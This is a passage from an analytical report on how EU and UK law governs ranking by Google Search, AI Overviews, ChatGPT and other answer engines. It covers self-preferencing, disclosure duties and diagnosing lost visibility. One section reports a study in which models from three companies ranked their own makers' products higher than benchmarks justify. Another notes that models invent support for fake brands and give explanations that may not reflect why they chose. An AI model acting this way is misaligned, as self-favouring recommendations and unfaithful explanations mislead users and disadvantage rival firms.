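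Users may well miss the live prices. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that the figures behind the warning are all Google's own, so outsiders can't verify them. The loss of hotel traffic has some outside support. According to PPC Land, Mirai, which sells technology to hotels, found 30% fewer clicks and 36% fewer direct bookings for hotels in DMA countries than elsewhere. Both sides in the dispute have used such figures, because they agree that hotels lost visits but disagree about who caused the loss.

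Google says the law forced it to remove features. Thomas Höppner, the lawyer who represented the German publisher ActMeraki against Google, replied to an earlier version of this argument that the DMA never requires Google to remove direct links to hotels or push them down the page. He thinks Google chose to do so to set hotels against booking sites and blame the law. Online travel companies made the same accusation in a draft letter that Skift's *Online Travel to Google* described in 2024, after Google had tried a page of ten blue links for hotel searches in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. Höppner and the travel companies also have an interest in the dispute, but the Commission's order supports them on the narrow point that it requires equal treatment and doesn't name any feature Google has to remove.

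Google's evidence also compares the wrong pages. In the 2024 test, hotels lost more than 10% of their traffic and intermediaries' traffic stayed about level, but the test page had no map and none of the units that Google introduced in September 2026. Google's later tests presumably compare the new page with the old one. To show that equal treatment itself makes search worse, Google would have to test a page that keeps the live prices, filters and maps and gives rivals the same features. Nobody has published such a test. That page might also make search worse, since a dozen comparison services with equal boxes would take up a lot of room.

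Search Engine Roundtable found it funny that Google measures quality by visits to hotel websites and by how often people have to search again. It argued that AI Overviews and AI Mode also reduce visits to websites and lead people to search more.

### Applying the test to an AI answer

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. The press release announcing it, the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), says only that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both and that talks will continue. The analysis below applies the three-part test to them as an exercise, and no authority has ruled on any of it.

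Suppose Alice in Berlin asks Google's AI Mode for the best office chair under €400. The answer could contain several kinds of material.

| Part of the answer | Is it a separate service? | Does Google favour it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph that summarises chair tests from several websites, with links | Probably not, since search results may take any format | The test doesn't get this far | No breach |
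| Product cards from merchants' data feeds, with prices and filters, while comparison sites get a text link | Yes, by both of the Commission's routes | Yes, in information, display and interaction | Breach |
| The sentence "You can compare prices on Google Shopping" | Google Shopping is one | It depends how often answers name Google's service and how often they name rivals | Open |
| Product cards from whichever comparison service ranks first under rules that also bind Google's | Yes | No, if the rules are fair | Probably no breach |

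The second row is the easiest case. Google could move its old shopping unit from the results page into an AI answer, where it would use the same data and Alice could do the same things with it. It would be strange if the move made it lawful. The order against conduct with an equivalent effect seems aimed at such moves.

Hotels would work the same way. If Alice asks for a hotel in Paris and the answer includes a map, a date picker and four offers from hotels' feeds, the answer effectively contains the lodging unit. A footnote link to a booking site would not give that site equal prominence. Google could remove the map and picker or offer them to booking sites as well, as it could on the results page.

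The third row is harder. A sentence has no filters or pictures, so an operator can favour its own service only by naming it, putting it first or describing it more warmly. The Commission counts frequency of display as a form of prominence, so it could base a case on how often Google's service is named. One answer wouldn't be enough evidence, so the Commission or a rival would have to count mentions over thousands of answers. Google could defend a high count by arguing that its service is more popular or better. Article 6(5) allows a gatekeeper's service to rank first if the same conditions apply to everyone, so the dispute would then be about those conditions.

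Google could also contest the second part of the test, which is whether it ranks similar services in the same place. If an answer shows Google's product cards and mentions no comparison site, Google could say that the answer ranks no rivals. That would be a poor defence for an AI Overview, which appears on a results page where Google does rank them. It might be slightly better for AI Mode, which answers the user without the usual page of links.

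### Is the answer itself a separate service?

So far this section has treated the AI answer as a form of search and covered the services inside it. A bigger question is whether the whole answer is a Google service that Google places above everyone else's websites.

A Frankfurt court considered Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act in a case a surgeon brought over a Google AI Overview. The court dismissed his claim but confirmed that Google can be liable for false information in such summaries, according to PPC Land. It interpreted the article's idea of a separate product narrowly, which favours Google, but acknowledged that it is unsettled whether the summaries fall within the definition of a search engine. A national court's interpretation doesn't bind the Commission.

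The narrow reading fits the July decision fairly well for plain summaries. The Commission accepted that results may take any format, and a paragraph built from web pages still gives the user information from websites. But AI Mode can do much more than summarise. If a user asks it to translate a phrase, it does the same task as Google's translation box, which the Commission counts as a separate service because translating a phrase isn't searching the internet. By this logic, AI Mode would be a search engine for one question and a translation service for the next, and Google's duties would change with what the user typed.

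The Commission could also use competition law. On 9 December 2025 it opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment, and without letting publishers refuse and still keep their place in Google Search. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos to train its models, which its rivals are not allowed to do. It mainly concerns the content Google uses to produce its answers, so a finding against Google would not establish that the answers favour Google Shopping. To prove unlawful favouring, the Commission would have to show harmful effects, as it did in 2017.

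### Assistants other than Google Search

Article 6(5) applies to the services that the Commission lists when it designates a gatekeeper. Alphabet's list includes Google Search, Shopping and Maps, YouTube, Android and Chrome, but not Gemini, its separate assistant. AI Overviews appear inside Google Search, so it is much easier to apply the rule to them than to the Gemini app, even if both give Alice the same answer with the same product cards. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn, but in 2024 the Commission decided not to designate its search engine, Bing.

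ChatGPT's legal position is changing. In its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission included AI chatbots that offer search among the services entitled to search data from Google. Because it treats them as search engines for that purpose, it would find it hard to deny that ChatGPT is one when that status brings a duty instead of a benefit. Since August, ChatGPT has also been a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act.

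Neither step makes OpenAI a gatekeeper. The DMA has its own procedure, which presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other conditions, it is worth at least €75 billion and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for three years. ChatGPT now has enough users, but its search service dates only from late 2024. The Commission can also designate a company that doesn't meet these thresholds, after an investigation. The DMA can also cover virtual assistants, so ChatGPT could qualify as one of those as well as a search service.

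Until then, the older rule applies. If ChatGPT put OpenAI's own shopping service above others, a rival would have to prove that OpenAI dominates a market and that the circumstances make the favouritism harmful. A chair shop that still gets most of its visits from Google would find that difficult to prove today. It would get easier if shoppers moved to ChatGPT and the shop had no other way to reach them.

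### Models that prefer their makers

An operator may favour itself without having decided to, if its model's training happened to flatter the company's own products.

Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, looked for this in the market for AI models, the one market where every major operator sells something. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the companies' products for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks, then compared the rankings with the products' results on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Models from all three companies ranked their own maker's products higher than the benchmarks justified, by an average of 0.2 positions. The effect was strongest for OpenAI.

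A shift of 0.2 positions is so small that most users would never notice it. If the benchmarks put a company's model third, its own assistant might rank it third in four answers out of five and second in the fifth. But if the benchmarks put the model second, the same shift could put it first in one answer out of five, and a user who wants one recommendation will probably take the top one.

The comparison with benchmarks makes the finding useful because it separates favouritism from deserved praise. But benchmarks don't measure price or how pleasant a model is to use, so some of the 0.2 could reflect qualities they miss. It would be an odd coincidence, though, if each company's model were the one to pick up its own maker's hidden strengths. A model may also have more information about its maker's products, which would be an innocent cause with the same effect on rivals.

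The DMA makes no exception for unintentional favouritism. If Google's AI answers named Google Flights more often than equal treatment would allow, the Commission could count that as more favourable ranking without proving that anyone at Google intended it.

There are no agreed benchmarks for flight comparison sites, so a study of Google Flights would need another reference point, such as other companies' engines. Suppose Google's engine names Google Flights in 70% of its answers about comparing fares, while three engines from other companies name it in 50%. Popularity can't explain the gap, since Google Flights is equally popular whichever engine a user asks. The engines might be using different pages, which researchers could check by giving all four models the same set. If the gap remained, it would have to come from the model or its instructions.

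## What operators must disclose about how they rank, and whom they must hear

A chair maker that wants to know how an engine ranks firms can put thousands of test questions to it, as researchers do, or read what the operator must publish. In the EU, this duty to publish comes mainly from the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020 and protects firms that depend on platforms to reach customers. It covers search engines and online intermediation services, such as marketplaces and booking sites, through which firms sell to consumers. Its ranking rules apply to every search engine and marketplace, whatever its size, whereas the Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to designated gatekeepers.

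### The main parameters

Article 5 of the regulation requires a search engine to publish the main parameters of its ranking (the factors that matter most) and their relative importance, in plain language, and to keep the description up to date. A marketplace must set out its main parameters in its terms and conditions and explain why some matter more than others. The description should let a firm understand whether, and how far, its position depends on the characteristics of its products, on how relevant those characteristics are to consumers and, in a search engine, on the design of its website.

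If firms can pay for a better position, even indirectly, the operator has to describe how they can do so and what difference it makes. ErgoChair needs this description to know what it would get by paying, which it can't learn from the advertising labels covered earlier, since those only tell Alice that a particular result is an ad.

Article 5 also gives website owners the right to read a complaint that led a search engine to remove their page or rank it lower. If Firm A tells Google that ErgoChair's page copies its photographs, and Google removes or demotes the page as a result, ErgoChair may read what Firm A wrote. It has no such right when Google acts on its own suspicion of spam.

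The operator doesn't have to disclose its algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let somebody deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. But under the regulation's preamble, it can't use commercial interests as a reason to withhold the main parameters altogether.

Article 7 requires a search engine to describe any way it treats its own products differently from other firms' products. A marketplace must also give its main reasons. The regulation doesn't forbid such differences, although the DMA does for Google Search. OpenAI isn't a gatekeeper under the DMA, so if ChatGPT ranked an OpenAI shopping service above its rivals, Article 7 would require OpenAI only to describe the practice.

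A marketplace must also give sellers written reasons when it restricts or removes them, and all but small marketplaces must run a complaints system and name mediators. Search engines have none of these duties, presumably because they usually have no contract with the websites they list.

### Chatbots and shopping agents

This regulation is the source of the EU's definition of a search engine as a service for searching, in principle, all websites. Göhsl (2026) argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that an answer engine can fall outside this definition if it generates answers solely from its model and gives no explicit references to online sources.

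ChatGPT usually searches and shows links when somebody asks what to buy. The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a search engine in nearly the same words as the 2019 regulation, and the Commission has already designated ChatGPT under the DSA. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the 2019 regulation doesn't cover ChatGPT's search. It is doubtful whether the regulation covers answers that the model writes without searching, where the choice of firms depends on training alone.

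Göhsl points to another gap, involving AI agents that shop for the user. The definition of an intermediation service assumes that the platform has contracts with both the consumer and the seller. An agent can buy a chair for Alice on ErgoChair's website even if the agent's provider has no contract with ErgoChair. ErgoChair then has none of the rights of a marketplace seller, even if the agent stops buying from it.

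### A repeal in progress

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data and privacy law, but the regulation remains in force. Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The European Parliament had not adopted its own position, and talks can't begin until it does.

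The repeal has met little visible resistance from governments. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note from June, reported that they largely agreed on that part of the package. The rest of the note covered disagreements over trade secrets, cookies and reports of cyberattacks. EU leaders had asked for agreement on every such package before the end of 2026, but this one now looks set to miss that deadline.

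According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, the argument for repeal is that the DMA and the DSA have superseded the 2019 regulation. This is roughly true for large marketplaces but wrong for most search engines. The DMA's ranking rule covers only gatekeepers, and the DSA's duty to explain a ranking covers online platforms but not search engines. EU consumer law has a similar rule for websites that let people search several traders' products, but it exempts search engines because the 2019 regulation already covers them. Repeal would therefore probably leave an engine such as Perplexity with no general duty in EU law to explain how it ranks.

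Göhsl raises a different problem. The DMA takes its definitions of search engines and intermediation services from the regulation, so legislators would have to keep or replace those definitions. Göhsl wants legislators to use the opportunity to add answer engines and agents to the DMA.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 17 of the DSA applies to hosting services, which store what their users supply. If Reddit removes or demotes ErgoChair's post for breaking its rules, it has to give ErgoChair a statement of reasons covering the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. Reddit doesn't have to give one for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, so the operators of a network like the Chinese one couldn't use Article 17 to learn how Reddit had caught them. Article 17 generally doesn't help ErgoChair if an answer engine stops using its website,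 because the engine doesn't host the website for ErgoChair.

Article 27 requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, which choose or order what a user sees, and any options for changing those parameters. It covers Amazon's product listings and Reddit's feeds but, on a literal reading, not Google Search or ChatGPT's answers.

Article 38 does apply to very large search engines. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to judge things like a person's preferences or location. Google Search already has this duty, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet its new duties for ChatGPT. ChatGPT can search differently for two people because of their saved memories, so OpenAI would have to let users turn that off. The existing memory settings may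 already do most of this. Nobody has yet tested whether a written answer counts as the output of a recommender system.

A firm can benefit from Article 38 too, because ErgoChair and Alice could then ask the same question under the same conditions. The answers they get would still vary from run to run, but not because of the data the engine holds about each of them.

The DSA also gives regulators access to information that the public doesn't get. The Commission can require a very large search engine to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and the operator must pay for an independent audit every year.

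| Duty | Large marketplace | Google Search, including AI Overviews | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the main ranking parameters (2019 regulation, Article 5) | Yes | Yes | Probably, when it searches |
| Describe favourable treatment of its own products (Article 7) | Yes | Yes | Probably, when it searches |
| Give reasons for removing or demoting a user's content (DSA, Article 17) | Yes | No, for websites it only lists | No, for websites it only uses |
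| Explain recommender systems (DSA, Article 27) | Yes | No | No |
| Offer a version without profiling (DSA, Article 38) | If designated as very large | Yes | From the end of December 2026 |
| Rank by criteria blind to advertising and contracts (UK) | No | Yes, from 17 December 2026 | No |

### Britain's rule for Google

The last row of the table comes from Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can write rules for a single company once it finds that the company has strategic market status, the British counterpart of a gatekeeper. It made that finding about Google's general search service in October 2025 and imposed the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement on 17 June 2026. The requirement takes effect on 17 December and runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

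The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the rule itself. It covers the ranking and presentation of organic results shown to people in the UK, including results inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google's criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not consider whether a publisher

- advertises with Google,
- has another commercial or contractual arrangement with Google,
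- has withheld its content from Google's AI features, or from Google services outside search, or
- has exercised its legal rights against Google.

"Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, including ErgoChair. A magazine that stops buying Google ads, or a comparison site that sues Google, should rank as it did before.

The rule does not cover paid results or the amount of space Google gives them. Several firms asked the CMA to include them, some because the line between paid and organic results is blurring. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that it had seen no new evidence or arguments for widening the scope. Google can therefore rank every organic result fairly and still push them all down the page by adding ads.

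The rule also doesn't cover the Gemini assistant. OpenAttribution.org's *Fair Ranking CR*, a response to the consultation, notes that the CMA left Gemini out of its finding about Google's search service, although AI Mode is already closer to Gemini than to a results page. OpenAttribution.org asked the CMA to cover any feature that uses pages collected for search to answer questions, whatever Google calls it, but the CMA covered AI features offered within general search. If Google moved shoppers from AI Mode to Gemini, the rule would no longer protect them.

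### Publishers that opt out

The clause on withheld content complements the Publisher Conduct Requirement, which the CMA imposed on Google two weeks earlier, on 3 June. Google must give publishers effective controls to keep their content out of its generative AI, provide them with figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit them clearly. It may not rank a publisher lower as a punishment for using the controls.

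CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include Google, asked the CMA in its response to confirm that a publisher that opts out of AI features may be less prominent in them (CCIA, 2026). The CMA did not add this, but it had little need to, since an AI Overview can't draw on a page that Google isn't allowed to use for it. The protection matters in the ordinary search results, where opting out should not lower the page's rank.

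Opting out could still make AI answers worse for Alice. A magazine that depends on readers and subscriptions has a reason to withhold its chair test, because readers who get the verdict from the answer may not visit. Firm B has no reason to withhold its "best office chairs" list, because it wants the list to appear in as many answers as possible. In the earlier example with a cutoff of four pages, if the magazine and the independent reviewer both opted out on Tuesday, the engine would keep the forum thread and three pages from firms that sell chairs: Firm B's list, Firm C's guide and the shop catalogue.

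### Google's own services in the UK

Google must apply the same objective criteria to its own products and services as to equivalent ones from third parties. According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, this rule covers where Google places a feature but not what the feature contains. Google may include only its own data in its Flights Module, as long as it positions the module on the page by the same criteria as everything else.

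The EU's July decision against Google goes further by treating such a box as a separate service whose rivals must get equal prominence. The CMA may address specialised search services in later measures. In the meantime, the distinction between fair ranking and self-preferencing is unclear, a complaint that researchers quoted in the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google's web search dominance could address a "fundamental asymmetry"* made about the draft.

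Google may depart from equal treatment while it tests a new feature on the public, but only for as long as it strictly needs to learn how useful the feature is, and for no more than six months. Google had asked for the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, but the CMA allows that only in cases it approves in advance.

### Notice before a change

Google must tell the public about material changes to its ranking before it introduces them in the UK. How much notice it must give depends on whether publishers can do anything about the change.

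| Kind of change | Minimum notice | The CMA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable: a publisher can avoid or reduce the effect | 30 business days (six weeks) | The site reputation abuse policy; a ban on pages that hijack the browser's back button |
| Significant and explainable: rankings may shift a lot, and Google can explain what is changing and why | 15 business days (three weeks) | BERT, a language model that Google added to search in 2019; a February 2026 update to its Discover feed |

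Some publishers asked for three to six months' notice of major changes. Google replied that delays would expose British users to spam for longer, and that three weeks is plenty when publishers can't do anything specific to prepare. The CMA accepted this reasoning but encouraged Google to give longer notice of changes with a wide impact.

If Google decided to demote self-promotional listicles, the change would almost certainly be actionable, because Firm B can take its list down. Firm B would get six weeks' warning, which it could use to delete the list or move its praise to another site.

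### Who gets a hearing

Google has to provide a process for ErgoChair to give feedback about a material change. ErgoChair has to argue that the change harms the working of a UK market in a way that doesn't reflect the change's stated purpose. If ErgoChair complains only that it now ranks below Firm A or that it dislikes the policy, the process doesn't cover it.

Google must report to the CMA once at least 50 different publishers have given feedback on the same change within 30 business days of the end of the change's rollout. Google then has up to 15 business days to send the details, so the CMA may not learn of a problem until nine weeks after it began. The threshold of 50 came from Google, which had also wanted the 50 complaints to focus on similar issues.

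A fixed threshold favours industries with many publishers. Separate brands and websites count as different publishers even when one company owns them, so a large newspaper group could reach 50 almost by itself. If Britain had only 30 makers of office chairs and a change wiped out all of them, their complaints would not trigger a report. The CMA can still take up a change on its own initiative, so the chair makers would do best to write to it directly.

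The first draft would have required Google to investigate whether its policies were harming a market and publish the result. Google objected that this analysis was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed. After a report, the CMA now expects to discuss with Google how to reduce the harm, without questioning the aim of the change. The discussion need not change the ranking.

A publisher that has received a manual action is in a stronger position because it can ask for reconsideration, and the CMA expects a substantive reply within 14 business days except in unusually complex cases. The process has problems besides speed. In one case the CMA described, a publisher sent seven requests about penalties on two sections of its site, and Google lifted one of the penalties and presented this as proof that its process works.

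If Google manually removes a site from its search index altogether, it must also offer an alternative way to settle the dispute. The CMA will let Google do this by extending to the UK the mechanism it already runs under the DMA. Publishers wanted this for other disputes too, especially where lost traffic does serious financial damage, but the CMA limited it to manual exclusions. So a firm has no individual appeal if an algorithm pushes its pages below an answer engine's cutoff.

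### Whether the rule fixes anything

Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) stresses that the CMA found no evidence of unfair ranking by Google after a twelve-month investigation. The CMA's case rests instead on distrust among businesses, which told it that they couldn't see how Google ranks them and that this uncertainty held back their investment. Google called this a chain of assumptions based on the claims of a few interested complainants.

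One of the complaints was that Google had raised Reddit in its results after signing a data deal with it in 2024. Google replied that the ranking change came in November 2023, months before the deal, and wasn't specific to Reddit. The dates support Google's account. But according to the CMA's *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary*, the regulator had not done a spot check of the Reddit example, which might have found evidence for the complaint. The lack of evidence is therefore weaker support for Google's position than Google suggests.

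Publishers wanted an independent auditor to examine Google's ranking processes at the start. Google objected to the cost and argued that the CMA was a better judge than a firm Google would have to pay. CCIA added that search changes too fast for the kind of outside audit that suits financial accounts. The CMA dropped the audit, and Google will instead submit an implementation plan followed by compliance reports, every six months in the first year and then annually if the CMA is satisfied.

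Google has a point about auditors who depend on the company they audit, but nobody can tell from the results page whether a ranking ignores advertising. The CMA would therefore have to look inside Google's systems or run an experiment like the one described earlier for ChatGPT. It has legal powers to demand the information and can commission expert reports.

### Secrecy against manipulation

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it also helps dishonest firms manipulate rankings. Google gives the example of PageRank, its signal for judging a website by the number and quality of links from other sites. Because the signal is widely known, websites buy links, which Google's algorithms can mistake for recommendations. Google therefore uses other signals to detect link buying and keeps those signals secret.

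Google also defended secrecy by arguing that competitors could copy what it disclosed and that its many algorithms change too often for a detailed description to be practical. It opposed having to name the publishers that a change would affect, partly because calling someone a spammer could lead to a defamation claim.

The regulators accept much of this. In its 2020 study of online advertising, the CMA warned that websites would game Google's search algorithm if they knew how it worked. Each rule therefore limits what the operator must reveal.

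| Rule | What the operator may keep back |
|---|---|
| 2019 regulation, Article 5 | Algorithms, and information that would with reasonable certainty enable deception or harm to consumers through manipulated results |
| DSA, Article 17 | The reasons for acting against deceptive commercial content posted in high volume |
| DSA, Article 27 | Everything except the main parameters, the reasons for their relative importance and the user's options |
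| UK Fair Ranking requirement | Minor daily improvements, the proxy signals behind a ranking score, information that *could* lead to manipulation or undermine the aim of a change, and commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm Google |

The British limit on disclosure exempts much more information than the one in the 2019 regulation. Almost any fact about a ranking could lead to manipulation, but few would do so with reasonable certainty, which is the regulation's test. Google had asked for an exclusion this broad in the rule itself, but the CMA put it in the interpretative notes, so Google would still have to meet the rule's requirement for "sufficient information".

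If Google withholds commercial information about a change, it must tell the CMA what it withheld and why. This requirement appears in the exemption for commercial information, so it isn't clear that it also applies when Google withholds something to prevent manipulation. It would be odd if it didn't, because the CMA could see a spam signal without using it to manipulate rankings.

Operators can avoid much of the conflict by publishing the rule and keeping the detection method secret. Under the CMA's notes, for example, Google must disclose the objective of a change to its ranking criteria but not the proxy signals. An operator could announce that it gives little weight to sellers' praise of themselves. This would show honest firms that another listicle is a waste of money without teaching dishonest firms how to disguise theirs. Publishing the signs that expose a disguised review would help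 only the people who write such reviews.

The harm also depends on how easily a firm can fake what the engine rewards. If an engine discloses that it favours pages with a current price and a warranty, firms will publish prices and warranties, which helps Alice. That works only if the engine checks the claims against another source, since sellers can lie, as in the *SafeGEO* experiments. Disclosing exact scores is a bad idea in any case. Firm C got above the cutoff just by rewriting a title, and if every seller could see the scores, they would all spend their time on similar rewrites.

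### Models that can't state their criteria

Even an operator willing to disclose its ranking criteria may not fully know them. It knows the parts of the answer engine that its engineers built, such as the sources of the pages, the filters and the cutoff. But it has no list of how much each factor counts when the language model reads the retained pages and names, for example, three chairs.

Asking the model to explain its choice doesn't solve this. A model will write that it chose a chair for its lumbar support, but it generates that explanation the same way it generated the choice, and the explanation may not describe what caused the choice. Models invented support for fake brands in Luo and Chen's tests, and brand names still influenced ChatGPT after Chen and Koudas told it that the names were random.

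The CMA's notice rule is weak on this point. A significant change needs notice only if Google can explain it, so an operator that swaps in a new model and truly can't explain why small firms disappeared from its answers would not have to give notice. The CMA includes BERT as an example, which suggests it would expect a general explanation of a new model. Google had also offered to publish an account of how it presents results fairly within AI Overviews and AI Mode. Neither would help a chair maker much if it described only what Google intended.

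But an operator can measure influences on its rankings that it can't explain. It can hide brand names, remove one page at a time, or change a date, and then count how often the answer changes. Article 5 of the 2019 regulation requires operators to disclose the parameters that matter most, including those they didn't choose on purpose. If tests show that a brand's fame raises a product's rank more than the product's price does, fame is a main parameter. Such tests cost money, but an operator that already tests every new model before release could add them fairly easily.

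### A useful disclosure for an AI answer

A disclosure that lists "relevance, quality and user context" would fit almost any engine, so it wouldn't help anyone. The table shows what an operator could publish for shopping questions. The operator and all the figures are invented.

| Subject | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Sources | Pages come from two search indexes and from product data that shops supply free of charge |
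| Competition for space | The engine reads about 25 pages for a question and cites about three |
| Sellers' own pages | Used for prices, sizes and warranties, but not as evidence that a product is the best |
| Payment | No payment affects which products an answer names; every shop pays the same 5% commission on sales |
| Own services | Answers about comparing prices name the operator's service 22% of the time and the most-named rival 14% |
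| Fame | Hiding brand names changes the top three products in 30% of test answers |
| Personal data | Location and saved memories affect the searches, and a setting turns both off |
| Latest change | A new model on 3 November cut the share of answers naming a small vendor from 14% to 11% |

The rows on payment and own services correspond to duties already in the 2019 regulation, and the row on personal data to Article 38 of the DSA. The figures on fame and on the latest change go beyond what operators publish now. They would be the most useful to ErgoChair, which could see that better text on its own page won't help much if the model ranks well-known brands higher. They would help a manipulator little, because a firm can't fake fame overnight, though an agency with hundreds of accounts might try.

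A figure is also easier to check than a promise to treat all services fairly. If the operator's service appears in 22% of answers, researchers can ask a few thousand questions and see whether they get about the same number. To check the promise, they would first have to agree on what "fairly" means. The operator should publish at least a sample of its test questions, along with the dates and the model version, but withhold some because firms will write pages aimed at the published ones.

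Individual answers need a shorter disclosure. Besides the note suggested earlier about Firm B's interest, Alice could use a way to see the searches the engine ran for her. A list of 25 pages the engine read and didn't use would interest ErgoChair more than it would her.

ErgoChair mostly wants to know whether the engine can reach its pages, whether a filter has blocked them and how often the model read them. An operator can answer these questions privately, as Google does when it reports manual actions in Search Console. The Publisher Conduct Requirement already obliges Google to give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI features. If those figures also included how often the engine retrieved a page without citing it, ErgoChair could tell whether it had a retrieval problem or a writing problem, without Firm B seeing the data.

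## When a firm disappears from answers: causes, proof and responsibility

ErgoChair has no figures on how often ChatGPT retrieves its pages. It may suspect a problem only when an employee asks for the best office chair and the reply names other firms. ChatGPT or ErgoChair's website may have changed. Perhaps nothing changed, and the employee just got one of the answers that leave ErgoChair out.

### Answers that change by themselves

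Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a market research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a start-up that tracks AI answers, published a test of this in early 2026. Volunteers ran 2,961 prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. ChatGPT or Google had less than a 1 in 100 chance of returning the same list of brands twice. The chance of the same list in the same order was closer to 1 in 1,000, MediaPost reported.

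The list of firms an answer engine names can differ nearly every time while each firm's rate of mention stays the same, so this variation is less bad for a firm than it sounds. Suppose ten chair makers each have a 50% chance of appearing in any answer, independently of one another. Two answers will name exactly the same makers with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

Similarly, *Study: AI Tools Give Wildly Inconsistent Brand Recommendations* (2026) found that the share of answers naming a brand held up over 60 to 100 runs, which contradicted the initial hypothesis. Volunteers who phrased their requests very differently still got a consistent core of brands. Search Engine Land concluded that a brand's position in the list is effectively meaningless, and noted that Fishkin had left open how many runs make the share reliable. Gumshoe.ai has an interest in the finding that tracking can work,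 though the finding about positions hurts any tracker that sells position data.

Cited websites may be less stable than brands. When Wen and colleagues reworded questions, the Gemini models changed their cited websites every time, while GPT-5.4 did so for 83.3% of questions, GPT-4.1 for 46.7% and GPT-4o for 13.3%. The researchers didn't repeat any question in its original wording, so the test can't show how much of this was chance. That matters to ErgoChair because writing for more phrasings could only help with changes caused by the wording.

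### When a fall is more than chance

Suppose ChatGPT names ErgoChair in 30% of its answers. Even with nothing wrong, the chance that five checks all miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. It takes 13 checks to bring that chance below 1%. If ErgoChair doesn't know its usual rate, it can conclude even less from five misses, since they are compatible with any true rate up to about 45%.

Now suppose ErgoChair asks 100 times in September and 100 times in October, and its mentions fall from 30 to 18. The usual test compares the drop with the variation that chance would produce, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates and *n* is the number of runs in each month:

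*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2 × *p̄* × (1 − *p̄*) / *n*) = 0.12 / √(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 1.99

The conventional threshold is 1.96, so the fall is barely significant. A common correction for small counts lowers *z* to 1.82, below the threshold. The test also assumes that ErgoChair made only one comparison. If it made the same comparison every week for a year and nothing changed, it should expect one or two apparent falls of this size. An agency that watches 40 clients would see about one such fall a week, and could take credit for the recovery that usually follows.

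By the earlier formula for testing advertising, ErgoChair would need about 195 runs in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 18%. Wen and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 GPT-5.4 queries with web search at $325, so all 390 runs would cost about $13. Timing is harder, because ErgoChair needs the September runs before it knows it has a problem.

### Finding the step that failed

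Once ErgoChair is fairly sure that the fall is real, it can look for the cause.

| Cause | What ErgoChair would notice | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Missing from some answers, present in others | Repeat the question a few hundred times |
| A page the engine can't read | The engine stops citing ErgoChair's site on every subject | Look for failed crawler visits in the website's logs |
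| A change in the search index, or in how the engine searches it | Many unrelated sites rise or fall on the same day | Compare the search results that the API returns with saved ones |
| A new model | Mentions change even with search switched off | Give the old and new models the same saved pages |
| Automatic demotion | One kind of page falls, such as "best" lists, perhaps in ordinary search too | See whether other firms' pages of that kind fell |
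| Manual action by Google | A notice in Search Console | Read the notice |
| The firm's own opt-out | The engine's crawler stops collecting pages after a change of settings | Check when somebody last edited the site's crawler rules |

Some checks work only if ErgoChair saved ChatGPT's earlier answers, along with their dates, the model's name and the search results. Suppose it did. In September, ChatGPT's search returned a page about ErgoChair in 70 of the 100 runs, and 30 of those answers named ErgoChair. In October, the search returned such a page in 42 runs, and 18 of those answers named it.

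| | Runs that retrieved a page about ErgoChair | Answers naming ErgoChair | Share named, given retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| October | 42 | 18 | 43% |

The model used ErgoChair's pages just as readily in October, so a new model is unlikely to be the cause. The fall from 70 to 42 also gives a *z* of about 4, a much clearer signal than the fall in mentions, because the count of mentions is affected by randomness in both the search and the model. ErgoChair still has to find out whether the engine can't read its pages, ranks them lower or has changed its searches, but it can stop rewriting its product descriptions to suit the model.

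### Why engines pass over a page

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, classified the reasons an engine leaves a page uncited. They had a language model compare 949 pairs of pages. In each pair, an engine had retrieved both pages for the same question but cited only one.

In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page lacked what the question asked for. A page on British tax deadlines, for example, doesn't answer a question about American ones. In 23.6% the page had a technical fault, such as blocked access or text that appears only after a script runs. In 5.4% it had the right information but presented it badly. For the remaining 5.5%, the researchers attributed the omission to the engine, which may have run out of room or chosen a more authoritative source with the same facts. Three people relabelled 100 of the pairs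 and agreed with 84% of the model's labels.

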